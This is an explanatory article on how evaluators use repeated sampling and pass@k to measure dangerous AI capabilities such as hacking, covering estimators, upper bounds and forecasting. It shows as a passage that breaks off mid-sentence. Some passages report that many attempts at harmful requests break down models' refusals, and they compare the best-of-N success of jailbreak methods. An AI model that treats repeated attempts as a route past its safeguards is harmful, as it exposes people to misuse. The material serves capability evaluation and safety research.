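# Repeated sampling and pass@k in measuring dangerous AI capabilities

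## Why the number of attempts matters when testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI developers, government institutes and specialist companies run these tests, and developers use the results to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be. Evaluators usually give the model the same task several times, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next try. The danger they report therefore depends on how many attempts they make and how they count them. If a model succeeds on one attempt in fifty, its success rate is only 2%, but someone who needs just one success and can make a few hundred attempts is almost certain to get it.

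Repeated sampling means running the same model on the same task many times, without carrying anything over between attempts. The corresponding measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k originated in tests of models that write code, and safety evaluators adopted it later.

### Tasks and attempts

Early tests for dangerous capabilities were fairly informal. According to the policy paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), evaluators at that time mostly chose an undesirable behaviour and tested for it with improvised methods, such as red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke the behaviour). The later work surveyed in *FUSE* (2026) includes question sets on hazardous knowledge, hacking exercises, and tests of self-proliferation, a model's ability to spread copies of itself. In many of the newer tests, the model works as an agent, using tools such as a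 command line to pursue a goal over many steps.

In these tests, a task is a fixed goal in a fixed environment, such as gaining administrator access to a particular machine. An attempt (also called a run, sample, rollout or trial) is one complete run at the task from the same starting point. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an analysis by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, describes the usual procedure. The model works step by step until it succeeds or reaches a limit set by the evaluator, often a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write during the attempt. The evaluator then restores the starting point and begins again. If 22 of 100 attempts succeed, the estimated per-attempt success rate, p, is 22%.

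Attempts at the same task differ because a language model's output is partly random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software running it normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. In a short answer, this may only change the wording, but in a long hacking task the differences accumulate. Suppose a machine runs six services and one of them has a flaw. The same model attacking the same machine might check the flawed service first in one attempt and break in within minutes, but spend its whole budget on the other five in another.

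Irregular argues that a model may have an ability but express it inconsistently, so repeated failure is weaker evidence of inability in a model than in a person. People find this hard to get used to, because a student who fails the same exam nine times probably does not know the material.

Hacking tasks suit repetition well because a computer can reset the target and check the result. Evaluators mostly use two kinds. In the first, a capture-the-flag task (CTF), the model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". Retrieving the flag proves success, so grading is automatic. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) note in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that evaluators often adapt CTFs from human competitions. A speaker from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised a drawback in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, which is that competitors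 post their solutions online.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model can attempt a multi-step attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges that AISI built, one for a 32-step attack on a corporate network and one for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the corporate range. That range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

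### From test results to safeguards

Developers connect these results to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve company policies and lists such thresholds as a common element.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI). A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model can reach High by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended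 real systems without human help.

OpenAI begins with automated tests. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the dangerous level. The results go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has reached that level, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper work, such as probing by human experts or laboratory studies. The committee weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations.

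Other developers have their own versions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level to give the company warning before a model reaches it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists thresholds and the safeguards each calls for, but Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed one.

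OpenAI's threshold definitions describe what a model "can" do, or what it can help someone do, but none includes a success rate. Somebody therefore has to decide how often a model must succeed to count as capable. Every indicative threshold requires the same decision. A model will reach a threshold of solving half of a set of tasks sooner if it is allowed ten attempts at each task than if it is allowed one, so the number of attempts counted can change the date on which a developer has to strengthen its safeguards, even if the model is the same.

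### Showing that a model can, and showing that it cannot

The number of attempts matters very differently depending on whether an evaluator wants to show that a model can do something dangerous or that it cannot.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then still in development. OpenAI had not shown that Astra had the capability, but the fact that it could no longer rule it out was enough for the company to tighten its security and pause internal work that fell short of the new requirements.

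OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the positive evidence, which came over the following weeks. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the host machine. It also took over a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model with strengthened protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

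For this kind of evidence, the number of failed attempts hardly matters, because a browser attack that took five hundred attempts still works. But one success only shows that the model can do that particular task. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers "many" hardened systems, so breaking a single browser would not have been enough to meet it. The success must also be genuine. Astra scored 100% on a public exploit-writing benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training and built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws to check.

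Showing that a model cannot do a task is much harder than showing that it can. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will fail ten attempts in a row about 90% of the time, and a hundred in a row about 37% of the time. Ten failures therefore give an evaluator almost no evidence about whether the true rate is 1% or zero. The difference matters because an attacker with money for a thousand attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once if the rate were 1%.

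Failures can also mislead for reasons other than chance. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the industrial range when AISI tested it. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the model had changed, this does not prove that the earlier version would have succeeded with more attempts, but it does show that a finding that a model cannot do a task may soon be out of date.

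For reasons like these, OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world. It tries to push that bound up by testing at the strongest settings, with the best available tools, on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put the idea of a lower bound into mathematics. They arrange dangers on a single scale of severity, y. The model's true level is $y_t$, and the evaluator's estimate, $\hat{y}$, is the highest level at which any test records a success. Tests above the model's true level always fail, by assumption, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The probability that the evaluator misses a threshold $y^*$ which the model has in fact crossed is then

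$$F(y^*) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

where r(u) stands for the sensitivity of the tests around severity u. The chance of a miss shrinks as the tests become more sensitive, and also as the model moves further past the threshold. With insensitive tests, then, evaluators still notice the crossing eventually, but late.

The formula has no term for the number of attempts, but one could be added. If the integral equals 1, the evaluator misses the crossing 37% of the time. Running the whole set of tests a second time would square that figure, reducing it to about 14%, if the two rounds were independent. Often they would not be, because a model that fails for lack of some piece of knowledge will fail the second round for the same reason.

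Irregular is more willing than OpenAI to draw conclusions from an unbroken run of failures, and treats a task that a model never solves as a likely boundary of its ability. But it asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 of computing is very different from one abandoned after $2. By the arithmetic above, the strength of the evidence depends mostly on how many attempts that money bought. Ten failures at a difficult task are weak evidence of a boundary, while several thousand are fairly strong evidence, at least for the tools and settings that the evaluator used.

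### The argument for counting many attempts

One argument is that evaluators should measure danger by pass@k with a large k. A defender has to stop every attack, because an attacker needs only one to work and can discard the failures. An average over attempts measures the model's reliability, which matters to an ordinary customer but not to the attacker. On this view, the success rate for single attempts understates the threat, sometimes enormously.

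Irregular reasons in much the same way but prefers to express the result in dollars. If a model solves a task in 1% of attempts and each attempt costs $1, an attacker can expect to spend about $100 per success, which many criminals can afford. The company has in mind an attacker with modest means who targets many systems and does not care which one they break into. It treats separately the skilled, often state-backed group that wants to get into one specific live system without being noticed.

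The general argument depends on four premises.

1. Another attempt costs little. At $1 an attempt, an attacker with $1,000 can make a thousand of them.
2. A failure leaves the target and the attacker where they were. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer can restart it after every crash, and nobody else finds out.
3. The attacker can tell which attempt worked. If the goal is to open an encrypted file, the file either opens or stays shut.
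4. The attacker's attempts resemble the evaluator's. If the evaluator gave the model a command line and 100 million tokens per attempt, so does the attacker.

A large k is realistic when attempts are cheap. Dividing an attacker's budget by the price of an attempt gives the number of attempts they can afford, which suggests how large k should be. If failed attempts don't affect later ones, every attempt has the same chance of success, and an evaluator can calculate the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts without observing an attacker make them. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of the k outputs succeeds, but an attacker must also be able to identify that output to use it.

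The fourth premise is that the figure measured in testing also holds in the real world, but real users could do better or worse. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that an evaluator's arrangement of tools is just one that an adversary might use, and an adversary might build a better one. Google also allows that outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. But an amateur who cannot reproduce the evaluator's setup would do worse than the published figure.

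Even if we accept all four premises, pass@k would measure only part of the risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda divide risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating the damage when it does. A success rate, over any number of attempts, helps estimate the frequency, but it doesn't show whether criminals would bother to use the model or how much harm they would do with it. Their example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money. Language models have been able to write convincing phishing emails for years. But the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, perhaps because writing the email was never the difficult part.

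## What pass@1 and pass@k measure, and how they are estimated

Both measures start from p, the per-attempt success rate, which evaluators can't observe directly and have to estimate from counts of successes and failures.

Pass@1 is p averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. A model that solves one task in half of its attempts and another in none has a pass@1 of 25%. Pass@k averages over tasks in the same way, but uses the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For a single task, the easiest way to calculate it is through the chance that every attempt fails. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and

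$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If p is 2%, pass@k is about 18% for 10 attempts, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. The model needs 50 attempts per success on average, but a set of 50 attempts will contain no successes more than a third of the time. A 95% chance of at least one success requires 149 attempts.

For a whole benchmark, the evaluator has to apply the formula to each task and then average the results. Averaging p first gives a different answer, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Suppose p is 4% on one task and zero on another. The average is 2%, which would give a pass@50 of 64%. But the model never solves the second task, so the true pass@50 is about 44%.

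The formula also requires attempts to be independent, with the same p. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that this excludes methods in which a model learns from its earlier failures, for example by repairing a program after reading the error messages. An attacker can use such methods, but pass@k does not measure how well they work.

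### Origins in code generation

Pass@k grew out of *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), a project on turning pseudocode, an informal line-by-line description of a program, into working C++. The system produced up to 100 candidate translations of each line and then tried out whole programs, starting with the most probable combination. The researchers reported the "success rate at B", the fraction of programs the system got right within B trials. It solved about a quarter of them with one trial, and its best version solved 44.7% with 100 trials. The trials were not independent, because the system never tried the same combination twice and its best versions used compiler errors to guide the search.

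The modern version comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which credited the measure to Kulal's group but applied it to independent attempts. Chen's group gave Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, 164 hand-written programming problems, each with automatic tests. An attempt succeeded if the code passed all the tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

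Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, depends on k. For one of their smaller models, a temperature of 0.2 gave the highest pass@1 and 0.8 gave the highest pass@100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include one that works. So p depends on the settings as well as the model. An evaluator who measures p at the best setting for a single attempt, and then puts it into the formula with k = 100, may underestimate the chance of success for an attacker who raises the temperature.

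### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to make exactly k attempts at each task and record whether any of them succeeded. Chen and colleagues rejected this because the result varies too much from one evaluation to the next. They made n attempts at each task, with n at least as large as k (200 attempts, for values of k up to 100), counted the successes, c, and used the estimator

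$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of possible selections that contain no success. Suppose one of a model's five attempts succeeds and k is 2. Six of the ten possible pairs consist of two failures, so the estimate is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. If fewer than k attempts failed, every selection must include a success and the estimate is 100%.

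This estimator is unbiased, which means that if an evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times, the average estimate would equal the true pass@k. The reason is fairly intuitive. Any k of the n attempts are themselves k independent attempts, so they all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and averaging over every possible selection doesn't change that. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ selections, so the expected number that contain only failures is

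$$\mathbb{E}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\right]=\binom{n}{k}(1-p)^k$$

Dividing both sides by $\binom{n}{k}$ shows that the fraction in the estimator equals $(1-p)^k$ on average. Chen and colleagues give a longer derivation of the same result in their appendix.

Estimating p as c/n and putting that into $1-(1-p)^k$ is simpler, but this plug-in method gives results that are too low on average. The curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as p rises, so overestimating p by some amount raises the pass@k estimate less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. For example, if p = 2%, the true pass@10 is 18.3%, but the plug-in method gives an average of 12.3% with 10 attempts per task and 17.6% with 100. Two evaluators testing the same model would therefore report different figures because one of them made more attempts. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this error is unsafe because it makes the model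 look less capable than it is.

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. Suppose an evaluator runs 16 attempts at a task, one succeeds, and they want to estimate pass@12. Of the 1,820 ways to choose 12 attempts, 455 leave out the success, so the estimate is 75%. Without that one success, it would have been zero. If the true p is 2%, pass@12 is about 22%, but the estimate will be zero 72% of the time and at least 75% the rest of the time.

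The noise is worst when k is close to n, as Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Don't Pass@k*. To reduce it, *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on a newer kind of language model, recommends making two to four times as many attempts as k. It calculates that the remaining noise on a benchmark of 974 programming problems is at most 2 percentage points either way. This advice works less well with few tasks, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. On 20 hacking tasks, the same worst case would be about 14 points.

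The n attempts must also be complete, separate runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes implementations that count each automatic test of a single piece of code as an attempt. Code that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and code that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, although in both cases the agent tried once and failed. Counting the steps of one long cyberattack as separate attempts would be the same mistake.

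The estimator does not exist for k larger than n. An evaluator who wants to estimate pass@1000 from 10 attempts per task has to extrapolate, which requires assumptions about how p varies between tasks.

### What zero successes prove

If a model fails all n attempts, the estimator gives 0% for every k up to n. Milletarì and Kundu note that the usual estimate of the estimator's standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is also zero. Taken literally, a standard error of zero would mean that the model certainly can't do the task, even if n was only 3.

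A more useful calculation is how large p could be without making the failures surprising. By convention, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

Ten failures give an upper bound of 26%, and 100 give 3%. For large n the bound is roughly 3/n, so 1,000 failures give 0.3%.

Suppose an attacker makes n more attempts at the same task. If p is at the upper bound, the chance that they all fail is again 5%, so the attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This is true for any n, so even a thousand failures can't rule out a 95% chance of at least one success in the next thousand attempts.

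To rule out a high chance that the attacker succeeds, the evaluator has to make more attempts than the attacker will. If all n of the evaluator's attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is $1-0.05^{k/n}$. Bringing this bound below 50% takes a little over four times as many attempts as the attacker makes, and bringing it below 10% takes about 28 times as many. For an attacker who can afford 1,000 attempts, the 10% threshold requires more than 28,000 attempts by the evaluator, all of them failures.

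The upper bound is a worst case, and an evaluator may want a best guess instead. Hariri and colleagues propose a Bayesian method, which updates a prior (a starting judgement about which values of p are likely) with the results. Their default prior treats every value of p as equally likely. After ten failures, the estimate of p is then 1 in 12, or about 8%, and the chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts is 48%. After 100 failures, the chance of at least one success in the next hundred is almost exactly 50%. For a very hard hacking task, this prior gives too much weight to high success rates, because it treats a rate of 90% as just as likely as one of 1%. An evaluator with good reason to think the task was beyond the model would get a lower estimate, but their confidence in it would come mostly from that reason and very little from the ten failures.

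### Measures that resemble pass@k

Evaluators report several other measures that readers can mistake for pass@k. An invented data set shows how much the measures can differ. A model attacks three simulated networks, five times each. Each attack has ten steps and succeeds only if the model completes all of them.

| Network | Steps completed in each attempt | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10, 4 | 4 of 5 |
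| B | 10, 5, 3, 3, 2 | 1 of 5 |
| C | 7, 6, 2, 0, 0 | 0 of 5 |

The same fifteen attempts give the following results.

| Measure | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass^2 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| pass@1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 33% |
| pass@2 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 47% |
| Solved at least once in five | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Best score out of two | 100% | 64% | 50% | 71% |
| Best score out of five | 100% | 100% | 70% | 90% |

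Pass^k, usually read "pass hat k", measures reliability. It is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which for a single task is $p^k$, so it falls as k grows, whereas pass@k rises. It comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools and talk to users. The unbiased estimator is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of selections of k attempts that contain only successes. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) notes that the plug-in method, which underestimates pass@k, overestimates pass^k and so makes a model look more reliable than it is.

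*AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing agents, illustrates the gap with an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. Its estimated pass@8 is 100%, and its estimated pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten attempts are too few to support that interpretation. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is about 17%.

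When k equals n, the pass@k estimator reduces to "solved at least once." This result means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of attempts, since the number of tasks solved can only go up with more attempts. It is also the noisiest case. In the example, network B gets 100% because of one success, but a model with a 20% success rate would fail all five attempts about a third of the time.

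The best score out of k applies to tasks that award partial credit. On network C, it is 50% for two attempts and 70% for five, although the model never completed that attack. A reader who mistook the 90% average in the bottom row for a success rate would greatly overestimate how dangerous the model is. But partial scores contain information that pass@k omits, because a model that completes seven of ten steps is probably closer to success than one that completes none.

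The best score also doesn't show how much the attempts vary. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports one task on which three runs of the same model from the same starting point scored between 0 and 0.679. On another task, Opus and Qwen models both reached a best score of 0.80, but the Qwen model's other runs showed that it couldn't reliably repeat that score.

### What error bars should cover

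A published success rate is uncertain because it comes from a limited number of attempts and a limited number of tasks. The limited number of attempts alone can add considerable noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on a software-engineering benchmark and found that a pass@1 estimate from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. Claimed improvements in this field are often only two or three points.

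Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two kinds of uncertainty by treating the tasks as a random sample from a much larger population. For M tasks with n attempts each, the variance of the estimated pass@1 (the square of its standard error) is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{nM}$$

where τ² is the variance of p between tasks. More attempts shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. In Miller's example, in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one attempt per task to two cuts the variance by a third, and going to four cuts it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

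A common mistake is to pool all the attempts and treat them as independent. In their November 2026 framework, Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and got an average success rate of 48%. Pooling the 400 attempts gives a standard error of 2.5 points, while accounting for there being only 20 tasks gives 7.3. The corresponding 95% intervals are plus or minus 5 points and plus or minus 14 points.

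Their framework applies the same reasoning to pass@k and pass^k. They first derive the exact variance of each estimator for a single task. In the earlier example with n = 16, k = 12 and p = 2%, the pass@k estimate has a standard error of 35 percentage points, while the true value is 22%. They then add the variation between tasks, using each task's pass@k in place of its p, and repeat this step if the tasks fall into groups, such as different industries.

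Simpler methods also cover both kinds of uncertainty. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) estimates pass@k separately for each task and calculates the standard error from how much those estimates vary, which captures both the noise from attempts and real differences between tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, calculates intervals for pass@1 by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from its results, keeping all 20 attempts at each task together. Neither method helps when a model fails every attempt, because all the estimates are then zero and the error bars have no width. In that case the evaluator has to use the upper bound.

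With few tasks, intervals that reflect the full uncertainty are wide. Tironi and colleagues tested 20 models on 30 competition mathematics problems, using five attempts at each problem to estimate results for 60 attempts. Their 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. Every interval contained the result from 80 attempts per problem, but this is a weaker check than it sounds, because those attempts were at the same 30 problems, whereas the intervals also allow for untested problems.

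Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on the business tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability*. The training clearly raised pass@1, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. They conclude that the training mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already solve. If the same happened with hacking tasks, the higher pass@1 would make the model look more dangerous, but an attacker with 20 attempts per target would notice little change.

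A model that does better than another on one attempt may do worse on many, so a more stable estimate of pass@1 can't replace pass@k if the question is what someone could do with many attempts. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*. The chat-tuned version of a DeepSeek coding model beat the original on a single attempt but fell behind it as k grew, probably because its attempts were too alike. Hariri and colleagues would drop pass@k because it needs many attempts to rank models stably. In their tests on mathematics problems, it needed more attempts than their Bayesian estimate did, and on some benchmarks its rankings often failed to settle within 80 attempts. But they took the ranking by average accuracy, which is pass@1, as the correct one, so their tests show only that their estimate is a more stable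 way to rank models by pass@1.

Error bars should include uncertainty from the choice of tasks when a claim extends beyond the tasks tested. If an evaluator claims only that a model can complete one particular cyber range 30% of the time, all the uncertainty comes from the limited number of attempts, and the evaluator can reduce it by running as many more as the budget allows. But capability thresholds concern broad classes of targets, such as the "many" hardened systems in OpenAI's threshold, so error bars for claims about them should cover both attempts and tasks.

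Even those error bars assume that the tasks are a random sample of the targets that matter. Evaluators who adapt tasks from old hacking competitions or build a range by hand don't have such a sample, and as Milletarì and Kundu say, more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The tasks may also be related. If ten tasks all take place on the same simulated network, a model may solve most or none of them depending on whether it understands the network, so they provide much less evidence than ten unrelated tasks would. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

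## How success grows with attempts, and how it is forecast

An attacker can often make more attempts than an evaluator, so the evaluator needs to know how pass@k behaves beyond the range they tested. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (*Large Language Monkeys*, 2024) measured pass@k from k = 1 to k = 10,000 by making 10,000 independent attempts at each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems. Some of the sharpest gains came from weak models. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, pass@k for the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it rose from 0.27% to 57% for an even smaller model, Pythia-160M.

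They also tested models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults that an agent has to repair. Each attempt takes many steps, so they stopped at 250 per fault. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time repaired 43% with one attempt. With five attempts, the DeepSeek model repaired more faults than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one, at less than a quarter of the cost. These models are now far out of date, but researchers still test forecasting methods on Brown's data.

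These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt solved it. On SWE-bench Lite, automatic tests can find the successful attempt. For mathematics problems without such a check, Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer or using a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. Both methods stopped improving between a hundred and a few hundred attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts on MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but its accuracy with the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

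Most of the pass@k curves fitted a simple formula in which the logarithm of pass@k shrinks towards zero as a power of k. Models in the same family also had curves with similar shapes. If one model needs ten times as many attempts as a stronger model in the same family to solve a fifth of the problems, it will need roughly ten times as many to solve half of them.

### Why the average follows a power law

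On a single task, each additional attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 1 − p, so this chance falls exponentially. If p is 2%, the chance is 13% after 100 attempts, 1.8% after 200 and 0.2% after 300. Under a power law, the failure rate falls much more slowly, because it takes a doubling of attempts to reduce it by a fixed proportion. With an exponent of 0.3, for example, each doubling removes about a fifth of the remaining failures, and halving them takes ten times as many attempts.

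Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked how a benchmark could follow a power law if the failure rate on every task in it declines exponentially. They used Brown's results for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and a second set of results on 159 harmful requests. Models are trained to refuse such requests, but more attempts make it more likely that one will succeed. The failure rate declined exponentially on each problem and request, but the averages mostly followed power laws.

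The explanation is that p varies between tasks, and a few tasks have an extremely low p. Let f(p) be the density of tasks with success rate p. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if this density behaves like a power of p near zero,

$$f(p)\approx C\,p^{\,b-1},$$

then for large k

$$1-\text{pass@}k\approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

Here C and b are positive constants, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers between the integers. (They state the result for the negative logarithm of pass@k, which is nearly the same as the failure rate once pass@k is close to 100%.) The calculation is short. For small p, the chance that all k attempts fail is close to $e^{-kp}$, and averaging this over the tasks near zero gives

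$$\int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,C\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

They also proved the converse, that under mild conditions an exact power law in k implies this kind of density near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on using a fixed budget of attempts efficiently, also derives the power law from this kind of density.

After k attempts, most tasks with p well above 1/k have been solved at least once, and most tasks with p well below 1/k have not. Suppose 100 tasks have p between 1% and 10%, 50 between 0.1% and 1%, 25 between 0.01% and 0.1%, and so on, with each band holding half as many tasks as the one before. Each tenfold increase in attempts then solves roughly one more band and halves the number of tasks left, so the failure rate follows a power law with an exponent b of about 0.3. The chance that any given task remains unsolved falls exponentially with k, but the overall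 failure rate falls more slowly because harder tasks always remain. If the bands shrank more quickly, b would be larger and the failure rate would fall faster.

Llama 3 8B was an exception, because its refusals broke down faster than any power law would predict. Every request in the set succeeded against it within the number of attempts the researchers allowed, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed the rise in the average success rate.

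Schaeffer and colleagues offer two guesses about why so many benchmarks have the right kind of density. Designers may deliberately include a spread of difficulty, and researchers may be more interested in results that form a neat curve. If either guess is right, the exponent describes the benchmark as much as the model. No real benchmark can follow a power law forever, because it has a finite number of tasks. Once k is large enough, the hardest tasks account for nearly all of the remaining failure rate, which then drops exponentially, or levels off above zero if the model can't do those tasks at all.

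### Why pass@1 does not determine pass@k

Pass@1 alone does not determine how success grows with attempts. If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at every task in a ten-task benchmark, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@50 is 99.5%. If it instead always succeeds at one of the ten tasks and never at the other nine, its pass@1 and pass@50 are both 10%.

For a given pass@1, pass@k is highest when all tasks are equally difficult and lowest when the model solves each task either always or never. Putting the average success rate into the formula can therefore overstate pass@k, as *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a paper on how token budgets affect reasoning, also notes. An evaluator who knows only that pass@1 is 10% can conclude only that pass@50 is between 10% and 99.5%.

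The ranking of two models can therefore reverse as k grows. In an invented example from Wang and colleagues, model A has success rates of 0.1%, 70% and 90% on three tasks, and model B has 5%, 10% and 25%.

| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 13% |
| 10 | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 11 | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| 100 | 70% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that B overtakes A at roughly 20 attempts, but the formula gives 11. Model A makes almost all its gains in the first few attempts, then needs hundreds more to make progress on the third task. Someone choosing a coding assistant would prefer A, but B would be more useful to an attacker who can make 100 attempts at each target.

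The ranking of attack methods can reverse in real results too. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared several ways of getting GPT-4.1-mini to comply with harmful requests. One method had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but a higher rate by 15 attempts. A developer who measured only the first attempt would have misjudged which method was the bigger threat.

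### Forecasting from a limited number of attempts

The usual estimator of pass@k only works for k up to the number of attempts that the evaluator made at each task. The most common way to forecast pass@k for larger k is to calculate it for every k up to that limit, plot the results on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues list four flaws in this method.

1. The points are not independent. They all come from the same attempts, and for a task with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one value of k fixes the estimates at all the others.
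2. Some points are much noisier than others, but ordinary regression treats them all alike.
3. The benchmark may not follow a power law.
4. Even if it does, the power law may only appear at values of k larger than the evaluator can reach.

The last flaw is the hardest to notice. Suppose the failure rate is $0.9/k + 0.1/k^{0.2}$. The first term makes up most of the failure rate at one attempt, but the second falls much more slowly and eventually becomes larger. A line through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts a failure rate of 0.4% at 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 2.6%, about seven times as high. In tests by Kazdan and colleagues, straight lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

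A better approach is to estimate how p varies between tasks and calculate pass@k from that. Kazdan's and Feng's groups both do this with a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The method has four steps.

1. Make n attempts at each task and count the successes, s.
2. Assume that the tasks' success rates follow a Beta distribution, with density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. Its average, which is also pass@1, is α/(α + β).
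3. Find the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. For any candidate pair, the probability of s successes in n attempts is
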